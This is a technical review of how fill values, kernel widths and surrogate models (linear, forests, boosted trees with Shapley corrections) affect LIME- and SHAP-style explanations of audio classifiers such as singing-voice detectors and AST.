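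Eight excerpts is a small sample, so Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,800. They left out the dataset minimum because its explanations still varied from run to run, even with 70,000 masks. Explanations based on the excerpt average were again the most similar to those based on zero, while explanations based on noise often shared no components with them. The similarity between zero and the excerpt average makes sense if zero is an average level in this network's input.

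### Excerpts with a known answer

Because disagreement between fills doesn't show which fill is best, Mishra and colleagues built excerpts in which they knew where the voice was. They cut matching excerpts from the separate vocal and instrumental tracks of the 50 songs in the ccMixter collection. They divided each excerpt into ten segments and replaced three random segments of each instrumental excerpt with the corresponding vocal segments. This gave 2,000 excerpts, and they kept the 656 that the network correctly labelled as singing. SLIME then picked the three segments with the largest positive weights.

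| Fill | Found all three vocal segments | Found at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt average | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Excerpt minimum | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 18.3% |

The last row comes from counting the 120 ways to choose three segments out of ten. One contains all three vocal segments, and 21 contain two vocal segments and one instrumental one, so 22 of the 120 contain at least two vocal segments.

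All four fills beat chance by a wide margin, so SLIME does respond to the position of the voice. The excerpt average is clearly best at finding all three segments. On the easier criterion, it is only three or four percentage points ahead of zero and noise, a gap that could be due to sampling variation, since the 656 excerpts come from at most 50 songs. The excerpt minimum is worst on both criteria, possibly because songs rarely drop to near silence for a sixth of a second and then resume, but the study did not test this.

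Mishra and colleagues caution that the excerpts were unlike the training data. The network was not trained on ccMixter, and in its training songs a voice nearly always comes with instruments, whereas the spliced segments contained a voice alone. They expect that this made both the network's predictions and the explanations less accurate. The best fill for spliced excerpts might also not be the best for ordinary songs.

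The reference answer is imperfect too. The network classifies only the middle frame, so a vocal segment at the edge of the excerpt may not influence the output, and an explanation that leaves it out would be correct. A random moment of a vocal track can also contain no singing. Both problems lower the scores of good explanations, so 34% probably understates how often SLIME explained the network correctly.

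Using the test to select a fill, as Mishra and colleagues propose, creates a further problem. The test gives a high score to a fill whose explanations point to the voice, so if a network relies partly on the drums, a fill that hides this will score well. Once an analyst has used the annotations to choose the fill, agreement with them is no longer independent evidence that the network relies on the voice.

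### Masked copies as unfamiliar inputs

A network learns from complete recordings or photographs, so its training doesn't specify what it should output when half the content is missing. Jain and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. When they blacked out random patches covering half of each photograph, its predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which describe the pattern of black squares fairly well. When they removed a quarter of a photograph, most new predictions had little to do with its original content.

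They then ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. Blacking out LIME's top-ranked patches changed the network's prediction about as fast as blacking out random patches, so the black squares probably affected the prediction more than the loss of the content they covered.

Jain and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the network on photographs with half of their patches missing, after which its LIME explanations did better than random ones. The other was to use a vision transformer, a network that receives a photograph as a set of separate patches. A program can leave patches out of the set, so it doesn't need a fill colour.

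Dropping patches should also be possible with the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), which cuts a spectrogram into patches of 16 by 16 cells. Neighbouring patches overlap by six cells, so part of a dropped patch's content remains in the patches around it. To remove a region, an analyst therefore has to drop every patch that touches it. García-Peguinho and colleagues, who studied this network, used fills instead.

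Models with built-in support for missing values are not automatically safe. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that XGBoost, a program for boosted trees that accepts missing values, had a stronger bias with this feature than with average values as the fill on two medical datasets. Their measure of bias compares how often a model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

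$$\sum_k p'_k \, \ln\frac{p'_k}{p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of complete inputs for which the model predicts class $k$, and $p'_k$ is the same share for masked copies. If a detector labels half of all complete excerpts "singing" but only a tenth of the masked copies, the bias is 0.37. If the shares are equal, it is 0. The measure can count correct changes in prediction as bias, because some masks remove all the singing and the detector should change its label for those copies.

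Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the network's output scores without changing the network. Their method multiplies the scores by a matrix and adds constants, both fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked copy matches the original prediction for the complete input. On medical images, exam questions and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining did. However, an explanation then describes the corrected model. The fit also treats every changed prediction as an error, so it might shrink the effect of removing real evidence as well as the bias. The method can overfit when there are many classes. For the 527 classes in the next study, using the full matrix and constants would mean fitting 278,256 numbers.

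### What classifiers output when everything is masked

García-Peguinho and colleagues studied how fills affect three classifiers trained on AudioSet, a collection of ten-second clips with labels for 527 kinds of sound. The classifiers were AST and two versions of a convolutional network from *PANNs* (2019). AST and one of the convolutional versions were trained with SpecAugment, which masks random stretches of the training spectrograms. The other convolutional version was trained without it.

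The experiment used 50 clips from each of 22 classes, 1,100 in all, and three fills for the removed parts. The silence fill sets the strength of every frequency to zero. The mean fill holds each frequency at its average strength over the clip, which turns the clip into a steady drone. The noise fill gives each frequency random strengths in proportion to its average.

First they replaced the whole clip. The table shows the class the network predicted most often, with its mean confidence and the number of clips.

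| Fill | AST | PANNs without SpecAugment | PANNs with SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Silence (0.61; all 1,100) | Silence (0.33; all 1,100) | Music (0.19; all 1,100) |
| Mean | Mains hum (0.69; 857) | Buzzer (0.22; 273) | Sine wave (0.51; 295) |
| Noise | White noise (0.47; 969) | White noise (0.34; 618) | Static (0.23; 348) |

Most of these answers are reasonable. AudioSet has a class for silence, so a network that recognizes silence is correct. But an explanation treats the fully masked clip as if it contained no information. If an analyst uses the mean fill to explain why AST labelled a clip "mains hum", the fill replaces every removed part with hum, and the parts that really contain hum may appear unimportant.

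The mean and noise fills also retain something of the clip they replace. When the sound of frying food is averaged over time, AST labels it "mains hum", and it labels an averaged owl's hoot "sine wave". García-Peguinho and colleagues note that with these two fills, nobody can separate the effect of the fill itself from the effect of what it retains from the clip. Silence avoids this problem because it is the same for every clip.

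### Changes that a single-class explanation misses

For each partly masked clip, García-Peguinho and colleagues turned each of the 527 output probabilities $q$ into a score, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, which is zero when $q = 0.5$. A clip's scores are the coordinates of a point in 527-dimensional space.

Two points serve as landmarks: the output for the fully masked clip and the output for the original. A straight line connects them. As the analyst restores parts of the clip, the output moves from the first point to the second, but it doesn't have to stay on the line. The study measures how far it has moved along the line and how far it has strayed to the side:

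$$\tau = \frac{\Delta v \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}, \qquad d_\perp = \lVert \Delta v - \tau d \rVert$$

Here $d$ is the vector from the fully masked output to the original output, and $\Delta v$ is the vector from the fully masked output to the partly masked one. $\tau$ is 0 at the fully masked output and 1 at the original, and $d_\perp$ is the distance of the partly masked output from the line through those two points.

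In an invented example with two classes, the score for "dog" rises by 8 and the score for "hum" falls by 6 between the fully masked clip and the original, so the line between them is 10 units long. For one partly masked copy, "dog" has risen by 7 and "hum" by 1. The nearest point on the line is halfway along, 5 units from the start, and the copy lies 5 units to the side of it. The copy's total movement is √50, or about 7.1 units, so the sideways distance is 71% of the total. A surrogate for "dog" uses only the "dog" score, which has covered seven-eighths of the way, so it misses that "hum" rose instead of falling.

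Over about 95 million masked copies, the sideways distance averaged 41% to 53% of the total movement for AST and 67% to 77% for the two PANNs networks, depending on the fill. The sideways distance and the distance along the line are the two shorter sides of a right triangle, with the total movement as the longest side, so their percentages don't add up to 100%. Sideways distances of 41% and 77% correspond to distances of 91% and 64% along the line.

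García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that the fill causes responses that LIME and similar methods cannot observe when they assign weights. They are right, but some sideways movement would occur even with a perfect fill. If a clip contains a dog and a radio, a mask that keeps only the radio moves the output towards "music" and one that keeps only the dog moves it towards "dog", and neither output has to lie on the line. An explanation of "dog" is also meant to cover only that class, so a change in "hum" does not make its weights wrong.

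The direction of the sideways movement is better evidence against the fills. If the movement came only from the content of the clips, its direction should vary from clip to clip. For the PANNs network without SpecAugment, with silence as the fill, a single direction accounted for 32% of the variation across all clips, and that direction stayed almost the same whether most of a clip was masked or very little. The main direction also depended on the combination of network and fill.

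If a linear surrogate were right, keeping 2.5% of a clip would move the score for the correct class 2.5% of the way to its original value, on average over random masks. For AST, the score moved about 52% of the way with noise as the fill and 36% with the mean. A surrogate that adds up fixed weights can't reproduce such a jump. With the noise fill, the score also went past its original value when more than three-quarters of the clip was present.

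The replacement's effect on an explanation also depends on how much weight each masked copy gets when the surrogate is fitted. AST's outputs generally stray less as more of the clip is present, and LIME gives the most weight to copies that keep most of the clip. The PANNs outputs stray most when about half the clip is masked, and KernelSHAP gives those copies little weight.

### Training with masked spectrograms

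SpecAugment masks a few random frequency bands and time spans in each training example, so that the network learns to manage without them. Park and colleagues introduced it to make speech recognisers more accurate, but it could also help explain them, because masked copies of an input would be more like the examples the network was trained on.

The two PANNs networks were trained identically except for SpecAugment, so comparing them shows its effect. When removed parts were filled with silence, SpecAugment roughly halved the variation in sideways distance within a clip, from 14.6 to 7.5, and greatly reduced the distance itself in heavily masked copies. It made little difference with the mean and noise fills. Training with one kind of gap apparently does not prepare a network for other kinds.

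SpecAugment also made the main sideways direction less stable as the masked share changed, which makes it harder to estimate the effect of the fill and subtract it. AST, which was trained with masks, strayed least of the three, but it also has a different architecture. García-Peguinho and colleagues left out a version of AST without SpecAugment because it performed much worse, so we can't tell from their results whether training with masks or the architecture accounts for the difference.

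The masks used in training also remove less of the input than those used in an explanation. Gong and colleagues masked at most 192 frames at a time, just under two seconds of a ten-second clip, while a random LIME mask removes about five seconds. An analyst who can retrain the network could train it with masks of the same size and shape as those in the explanation, as Jain and colleagues did with photographs, but the explanation would then describe the retrained network.

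### A procedure for choosing a fill

No fill was best for every network in these studies. Bolaños and colleagues similarly got better results with noise for a network that counts drum hits, but with silence for AST. An analyst therefore has to choose a fill for each network, which takes four steps.

1. **List the candidates.** For each fill, record its value and the stage at which it enters: the recording, the transform or the normalized spectrogram. For singing voice detection, the list might include silence, noise, the excerpt average and an instrumental passage from the same song. These ask different questions. Silence shows what the network would output if the segment were silent, and the instrumental passage shows what it would output if the band had played on without the singer.

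2. **Inspect the fully masked output.** Run the network on an input that consists only of fill. If the original gets 0.9 and the fully masked copy gets 0.1, the components have a difference of 0.8 to account for. If the fully masked copy gets 0.7, they have only 0.2, and the network is treating the fill as singing. A low output does not prove that a fill is neutral, since noise may count as evidence against singing. To check, replace an instrumental segment of a sung excerpt with the fill and then with another instrumental passage, and see whether only the fill lowers the output.

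3. **Test on inputs with a known answer.** The excerpts should resemble the training data more closely than those of Mishra and colleagues did. An analyst with separate tracks can keep the instruments playing throughout and add the voice in a few segments, so that a vocal segment contains both. It is also safer to choose the fill on some songs and report the score on others.

4. **Report the results under several fills.** In the table of examples above, band 1 of the last excerpt is among the top three under all five fills, so its importance doesn't rest on one of them. No segment of the first excerpt passes this test, and any claim about one should name the fill that produced it. The fills should also differ from each other. For the singing voice network, agreement between zero and the excerpt average is weak support, because the two are nearly the same fill.

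## Choosing and fitting the surrogate

After an analyst has run the network on the masked copies, the rest of the procedure uses only a table of masks and outputs. Fitting another surrogate to that table takes little computation because it needs no further runs of the network. Trying several is worthwhile because two networks that behave quite differently can get the same explanation from one kind of surrogate.

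Take two networks, each with two components in its input.

| Components present | Network that needs both | Network for which either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Only 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first network has the same outputs as the small tree used earlier to introduce Shapley values. The second could be a singing detector whose input contains the same voice in two segments. Removing one input component ruins the first network's prediction but leaves the second's unchanged.

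If all four masks count equally, the best linear surrogate is $-0.1 + 0.4z'_1 + 0.4z'_2$ for the first network and $0.3 + 0.4z'_1 + 0.4z'_2$ for the second. Every estimate is off by 0.2, and two of them (−0.1 and 1.1) are not possible probabilities. For each network, the squared errors add up to 0.16 and the squared deviations of the outputs from their mean add up to 0.48, so R² is 1 − 0.16/0.48, or 0.67. The two surrogates have the same weights and differ only in their constants, which explanations usually leave out.

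### Kernel width

LIME's proximity kernel can separate the two networks. Suppose the distance is Euclidean, so that its square is the number of removed components. Each removal then multiplies a copy's weight by $q = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$, and the weighted fit gives each component

$$w_{\text{both needed}} = \frac{0.8}{1+q}, \qquad w_{\text{either suffices}} = \frac{0.8\,q}{1+q}$$

The table shows the results for three kernel widths, with R² weighted by the same kernel.

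| Width $\sigma$ | Weight of a copy lacking one / both | Both needed: component weight (R²) | Either suffices: component weight (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1 / 1 | 0.40 (0.67) | 0.40 (0.67) |
| 1.2 | 0.5 / 0.25 | 0.53 (0.80) | 0.27 (0.50) |
| 0.66 | 0.1 / 0.01 | 0.73 (0.95) | 0.07 (0.17) |

With a narrow kernel, the weights approach the effect of removing one component from the complete input, which is 0.8 for the first network and 0 for the second. Both values correctly describe the effect of a single removal, but someone who reads two weights of 0.07 may conclude that neither segment matters, although removing both eliminates the prediction.

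The usual argument for a narrow kernel is that a complicated model looks simpler close to the input, so a linear surrogate should fit better there. In the table, a narrower kernel improves the fit for one network but not for the other. The argument depends on the copies being able to come arbitrarily close to the original, but in LIME even the nearest copy is missing a whole component.

Near copies of the input are also rare. With 20 blocks there are about a million masks, and only 21 of them keep at least 19 blocks, so a random sample of 1,000 masks will rarely include any of those 21. If the kernel is so narrow that only those masks get meaningful weight, the regression has almost no data to fit.

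Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) observed this in *S-LIME* on a random forest that classifies wines. With a width of 0.1, nearly all the weight fell on the original input, and LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero. Raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. On the two wines they examined in detail, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs, and this share (R²) did not always rise with the width.

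Their remedy, S-LIME (short for "smoothed" LIME and unrelated to SoundLIME), fades components instead of removing them. Each component of a copy keeps a random proportion of its content, between $1-\sigma$ and 1, and the fill supplies the rest. For a sound, this would mean turning segments down slightly instead of cutting them out. All copies count equally, so $\sigma$ controls how different the copies are instead of how much each one counts. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the surrogate's weights approach the network's gradient with respect to the components.

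On two collections of time series, S-LIME raised the average R² for a deep network from 0.10 to 0.73 and from 0.44 to 0.87, with each method at its best width. But R² measures the fit on each method's own copies, and small fades are easier to fit than removals. S-LIME also tests a narrower question, since a small fade may have no effect when the input contains more evidence than the network's prediction requires. It is of little use for trees and forests, because their output is constant until a feature crosses a threshold. Small fades usually leave that output unchanged, and every weight is then zero.

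No single width suits a deep network. For three time series given to the same network, the best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, while with a logistic regression one width was best for all three. Gaudel and colleagues recommend choosing the width with the highest R², because for models whose important features they knew, explanations made with that width also identified those features best. Praher and colleagues found that R² could not be used to distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones. The two findings are compatible, because R² may help to choose a setting on average and still be a poor guide to whether a particular explanation is right.

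### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP also fits a linear surrogate, but its kernel and two constraints follow from the Shapley value, so there is no width to choose. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, write the regression as the following minimization, in which $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the components in $S$ are present, measured from its output on the fully masked copy:

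$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d} \sum_{S} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} \Big(v(S) - \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j\Big)^2$$

The fraction is the weight of one mask. Its denominator is zero for the empty and the complete mask, so their weights are infinite and the surrogate has to match the outputs for both exactly. In practice, the program enforces this by setting the surrogate's constant to the output on the fully masked copy and constraining the component weights to add up to the difference between the original output and that constant.

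With ten segments, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a mask that keeps one segment or nine, and 0.0014, about 70 times less, to a mask that keeps five. LIME's kernel would give much more weight to the nine-segment mask, which is closer to the original, than to the one-segment mask. KernelSHAP weights them equally because a Shapley value averages over every stage at which a component can be added.

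For both networks in the example, the constant is 0.1 and the two weights must add up to 0.8. The components are interchangeable, so each gets 0.4. The networks therefore have the same Shapley values, and KernelSHAP can't distinguish them. Its surrogate also fits worse than the unweighted one. It estimates 0.5 for each copy with one component, where the actual output is 0.1 or 0.9, and its R² over the four masks is 0.33. The worse fit isn't a defect, because KernelSHAP uses regression to calculate Shapley values and gets them exactly if it has every mask. R² is therefore the wrong measure for choosing between KernelSHAP and LIME.

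KernelSHAP gives an estimate when it uses only a sample of masks. If the network's output is a sum of separate contributions, the estimate is exact once the sample has enough different masks to determine the weights. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how close to linear the outputs are.

### A tree as the surrogate

A decision tree with two levels of splits reproduces all four outputs of either network, so R² is 1. A reader can see how the networks differ by comparing their trees. The first network's tree has a high output only in the leaf for inputs with both components present, and the second's has a low output only in the leaf for inputs with both absent.

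The difference disappears again if the analyst reduces each tree to one number per component. The Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.4 for both trees, because they are the same as for the networks. To preserve it, the explanation needs a term for the pair:

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v$ stands for the raw outputs in the table. The result is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 for the first network and 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 for the second. A positive value means the components have more effect together than separately, and a negative value means they duplicate each other.

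Many programs summarize a forest by its impurity importances instead. Impurity measures how mixed the outputs at a node are. For numerical outputs, it is usually their squared deviation from the node's mean. A component's importance is the total reduction in impurity from splits on that component, divided by the total for all components. In the tree for the first network, splitting on component 1 lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0.32, and splitting on component 2 removes the remaining 0.32, so the importances are 1/3 and 2/3. As with path contributions, the two differ because of the order of the splits, and a forest partly evens them out by using different orders.

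A reduction in impurity has no sign. The second network's tree has the same importances, and so does the tree for a network with outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the two components together lower the output. If a forest gives a guitar segment an importance of 0.3, the segment may have raised or lowered the probability of singing.

Trees can also overfit. With 20 components and 1,000 masks, a deep enough tree can memorize every output, including random quirks of the sample. Its R² on those masks would be 1 whether or not it had learned anything about the network. For a tree, the analyst should set some masks aside before fitting and calculate R² on those.

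### Probability or log-odds

The surrogate can estimate the network's probability $p$ or its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which García-Peguinho and colleagues used for their scores. In many networks, the last layer adds up evidence for a class, and a sigmoid function converts this sum, which equals the log-odds, into a probability.

Suppose a detector's log-odds are −2 with two segments removed, and each segment adds 3.

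| Segments present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 |
| One | 1 | 0.73 |
| Both | 4 | 0.98 |

On the log-odds scale, a linear surrogate fits exactly, with a weight of 3 for each segment. On the probability scale, adding the first segment raises the output by 0.61 and adding the second raises it by another 0.25. The segments therefore seem to duplicate each other, but the sigmoid causes all of this apparent interaction. A linear surrogate on the probability scale gives each segment a weight of 0.43 and has an R² of 0.92.

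Switching to log-odds does not fix every poor fit. The two networks in the first example produce only two different outputs, so the change of scale widens the gap between them but leaves R² at 0.67.

The scale should also match the question. A change from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as does a change from 0.01 to about 0.09. Someone who wants to know what could flip the label from "singing" to "no singing" may not care about the first change, but fitting a surrogate to log-odds counts both equally. Log-odds weights also do not add up to a difference in probability. An explanation should name its scale, because a weight of 0.4 is large for probability but small for log-odds.

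### Three surrogates on audio

Bolaños and colleagues compared linear regression, a modified KernelSHAP and a random forest on five audio tasks, with log-odds as the target. They did not test probabilities as the target.

| Task | Network | Recordings explained |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the spoken word "little" | Classifier on features from wav2vec 2.0; 82% accurate | 50 |
| Count kick drum hits | Similar, with a recurrent layer; 97% accurate | 50 |
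| Detect music | AST | 52 |
| Detect speech | AST | 71 |
| Detect a dog | AST | 44 |

For each recording, they made 3,000 masked copies with 20%, 30% or 40% of the sound removed. They did this once with silence as the replacement and once with noise, which gave six explanations per recording. They scored each explanation by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random segment inside the annotated event above a random segment outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

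The forest had the highest average AUC on every dataset, although its lead on the word task means little because all the methods scored nearly 1. Bolaños and colleagues conclude from the forest's lead that linear surrogates cannot adequately represent interactions between segments. This is plausible for a sound such as speech, which may fill so much of a clip that removing any one segment makes no difference. Measuring R² on held-out masks would have tested this directly, but the paper reports only localization scores.

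The lack of signs in the forest's importances probably did not raise its AUC. If a segment outside the event counts strongly against the class, a linear surrogate gives it a negative weight and ranks it last, while a forest gives it a high importance and ranks it near the top, which lowers the AUC. Still, a user of the forest would not know which highlighted segments supported the prediction.

The recordings were also easier than average, because Bolaños and colleagues explained only correct predictions and, for the three AST tasks, only those in the top half by score. This was reasonable, since a network that makes a mistake may have used something outside the event. But people often want an explanation precisely because a prediction is wrong.

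Neither the proximity kernel nor a penalty on large coefficients made a difference for linear regression. The kernel had little to down-weight, because the masks were drawn so that every copy kept 60% to 80% of the sound and stayed close to the original. With the cosine distance and width of 0.25 that Praher and colleagues used, such copies have weights between 0.44 and 0.84.

KernelSHAP worked much better after Bolaños and colleagues dropped the constraint that ties the surrogate's constant to the output on a fully masked recording. The constraint forces the surrogate through a point far from all the masked copies, which lacked at most 40% of the sound. García-Peguinho and colleagues also found that AST's output jumps when even a few percent of a fully masked clip is restored, so a linear surrogate tied to the fully masked output will be wrong almost everywhere else. Without the constraint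 and without heavily masked copies, the weights no longer estimate Shapley values. The benchmark therefore tests a modified version of KernelSHAP, and the random forest's better results aren't evidence against properly computed Shapley values.

Bolaños and colleagues also calculated a faithfulness score, which is the drop in the network's output after masking the highest-ranked segments. For the drum task, KernelSHAP ranked first on this score but last on AUC, so an analyst who chose a surrogate by faithfulness would have picked the one that was worst at locating the drum hits. The two scores had very different trends whether the researchers masked the top 1% of segments or the top 50%.

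In a final test, they planted a false clue by adding a cough at a random place in every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. A network trained on this data recognized happiness in similarly altered recordings with an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a network trained and tested on the originals, so it was clearly using the coughs. With silence as the fill, the forest ranked segments containing a cough above the others with an average AUC of 0.92. A developer who did not know about the coughs would have found them by listening to the highlighted segments.

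In one such recording, the forest's explanation of the network trained on unaltered speech gave the most importance to the word "great" and some to the cough. Bolaños and colleagues infer that the cough slightly affected this network's output. Impurity importances cannot show whether it made the speaker seem more or less happy.

### Shapley values from boosted trees

Running TreeSHAP on the fitted trees supplies the missing signs. *SurrogateSHAP* gives the following recipe, stated here for masked sound:

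1. Draw masks with the probabilities that KernelSHAP's kernel assigns, and run the network on the masked copies.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs, using the ones and zeros of the mask as the features. Choose settings such as tree depth by cross-validation, which means fitting the trees on part of the masks and testing them on the rest.
3. Run interventional TreeSHAP on the trees, with the mask of all ones as the explained input and the mask of all zeros as the only background example.

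The trees predict the network's output from a list of which components are present, not from the audio itself. TreeSHAP can therefore assign credit to a tenth of a second of audio or to a vocal stem, which it could not do for the tree trained on cepstral coefficients.

The resulting values are exact only for the trees. They add up to the difference between the trees' outputs for the complete and empty masks, which may be larger or smaller than the same difference for the network. Comparing the two differences is a useful first check and takes only two runs of the network. Even if they match, the individual values may be wrong, because errors on other masks can shift credit from one component to another without changing the total.

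*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) shows that if the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the network on every mask, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the correct one. This is because a Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, and each output can be off by $\varepsilon$. For example, if the surrogate's error never exceeds 0.05, a Shapley value whose true value is 0.4 can come out anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

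Computing the bound requires the largest error over all masks, including those never run, whereas R² on held-out masks measures a kind of average error. Heidari and Rabusseau found that held-out R² still tracked the accuracy of the Shapley values closely. They used networks that classify molecules and a surrogate built to follow the molecule's structure, so the relationship could be weaker for boosted trees and sound. They also warn that interaction values can be inaccurate even when R² is high.

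### Why boosted trees fit well

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, fitted boosted trees to language models and to a model that matches images with captions. They split each input into about 60 to 512 components, which were words, sentences or image patches. For an input with $d$ components, they ran the model on between $2d\log_2 d$ and $8d\log_2 d$ masks and calculated R² on 1,000 others. The boosted trees' R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear surrogate. The trees kept improving as the number of masks grew, while the linear surrogate stopped. By the same formula, a spectrogram divided into 24 blocks would need between about 220 and 880 masks.

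Trees do well here because when three words had a joint effect in the models, pairs of those words and the single words usually had effects too. In two of the tasks, removing one word from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time. A tree-growing program adds one split at a time, choosing each for its immediate benefit, so it can find the effect of one word first and refine it with the next.

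The program could fail on a network without this regularity. For example, the network described earlier outputs 1 only when two segments are both present or both missing. Splitting on either segment alone brings no benefit, so nothing leads the program to make the first of the two splits it needs.

Butler and colleagues also found that boosted trees fitted much better than random forests, which are poor at representing a sum of separate effects. Bolaños and colleagues used a forest and did not try boosting, so boosted trees might outperform the best surrogate in the audio benchmark.

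*ProxySPEX* does not use TreeSHAP. It rewrites the boosted trees as a sum of terms, one for each combination of components, and keeps about 200 of the largest:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

$F(T)$ is the coefficient for the combination $T$. For the network that needs both components, the coefficients are 0.3 for the empty combination, −0.2 for each component and 0.2 for the pair. For the network in which either component suffices, they are 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The two networks differ only in the constant and the sign of the pair's coefficient. A linear surrogate leaves out the pair's term. Shapley values can be calculated from the coefficients with a formula, but dropping the small terms adds a separate error.

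*SurrogateSHAP* keeps all the terms for that reason. On artificial problems with ten components and interactions of up to three at a time, its error after 512 queries was 0.010, compared with 0.085 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP also did well when the components' effects added up without interactions. Ten components have only 1,024 masks, though, so twice as many queries would have covered every mask and made any surrogate unnecessary. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the methods handle interactions than of when to use them.

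### Correcting the surrogate's error

The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. An analyst can therefore split the network's output $v$ into the surrogate's estimate $f$ and the error $v - f$, and explain the two separately:

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

Suppose a surrogate for the network that needs both components outputs 0.3 instead of 0.1 when only component 1 is present, and is correct on the other three masks. The surrogate's Shapley values are 0.5 for component 1 and 0.3 for component 2. The error, which is the network's output minus the surrogate's, is −0.2 on that mask and 0 on the others, so the error's Shapley values are −0.1 and 0.1. Adding these to the surrogate's values gives 0.4 and 0.4, the correct values for the network.

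With many components, TreeSHAP computes the first term exactly, but the second has to come from a sample. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, estimate it like this:

$$\tilde\phi_i = \phi_i(f) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S} \frac{a_i(S)}{Q(S)}\,\big[v(S) - f(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over $m$ sampled masks, and $Q(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$. The factor $a_i(S)$ comes from the Shapley formula, in which a subset of size $k$ has weight $p_k$. It equals $p_{|S|-1}$ if $S$ contains component $i$ and $-p_{|S|}$ otherwise. A positive error on a mask therefore raises component $i$'s value if the mask contains $i$ and lowers it otherwise. Every run of the network contributes to every component's estimate.

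Without the surrogate, the same formula would average the outputs themselves, which vary much more than the errors do. A better surrogate leaves smaller errors, which makes the estimate less noisy. Even with a poor surrogate, the estimate approaches the network's own Shapley values given enough masks, whereas uncorrected TreeSHAP values keep whatever error the trees have.

The masks used for the correction must be different from those used to fit the trees. Boosted trees fit their training data closely, so their errors on it are too small and would make the correction too weak. Witter and colleagues divide the masks into ten parts, fit the trees on nine, and measure the errors on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then average the results. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many runs, though any single run can be off.

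They tested the method on eight tabular datasets, with 40 queries per feature. The error in the table is the squared distance between the estimated and true Shapley values, divided by the squared size of the true ones.

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees with correction | 0.00014 |
| Leverage SHAP (KernelSHAP with better-chosen masks) | 0.00046 |
| Linear surrogate with correction | 0.00054 |
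| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Averaging over random orders of the features | 0.00148 |

The corrected trees were the most accurate on seven of the eight datasets, but the correction does little for a linear surrogate. If the analyst fits the linear surrogate with Shapley weights and corrects it on the same masks, the correction is exactly zero, because the regression has already captured everything a linear function can capture from those masks.

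The experiment favours trees in two ways, through the models it explains and the number of queries it allows. Witter and colleagues used neural networks only for datasets with fewer than 30 features, where they could run every mask to get the true values. For larger datasets they explained random forests, which are probably easier for boosted trees to imitate than neural networks are. With few queries, the trees fit badly and KernelSHAP is more accurate than the corrected trees. *ProxySPEX*, by contrast, beats KernelSHAP with up to about five queries per feature but falls behind at moderate budgets.

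The experiments with boosted trees used tables, text and images, so their error rates may not apply to sound. For the singing voice network with 24 blocks, 40 queries per block would take 960 runs, fewer than half of the 2,000 that Mishra and colleagues used for a linear surrogate in 2017. Testing the trees on another 100 masks, held out from fitting, would show whether they predict this network's outputs well enough to be worth using.

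## Checking whether repeated explanations agree

Two LIME explanations of the same prediction can list different segments, usually because each run draws its own random masks. Moving the boundaries between components or slightly altering the recording can also change the list. Knab and colleagues treat all of these as stability problems. An analyst can tell these causes apart by changing one at a time.

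| Suspected cause | Change between runs | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | The random seed | Input, boundaries, fill, kernel, number of masks |
| Boundaries | The position of the boundaries | Input, fill and kernel, with enough masks to make sampling error small |
| Small changes to the input | The input | Boundaries, fill, kernel and masks |

Each of these causes has a larger effect when weights are nearly tied. Suppose an explanation lists the top three segments, and the four largest weights are 0.30, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.10. If the third weight falls and the fourth rises by just over 0.005 each, the fourth segment replaces the third in the list. The same shift in the two largest weights would leave the list unchanged.

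The placement of segment boundaries can also change how segments rank. A drum hit inside one segment might give that segment a weight of 0.3. If a boundary cuts through the hit, two segments might get 0.15 each, and both would then rank below a segment with 0.2. Repeated runs with fixed boundaries can't detect this. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which compares ways of dividing images for LIME, deliberately fixes the boundaries and averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs, so its score measures only the effect of the random masks. To test the boundaries in a recording, an analyst can shift them all by half a segment and compare the weights moment by moment. Comparing them by segment number would be misleading, because each number now refers to a different stretch of sound.

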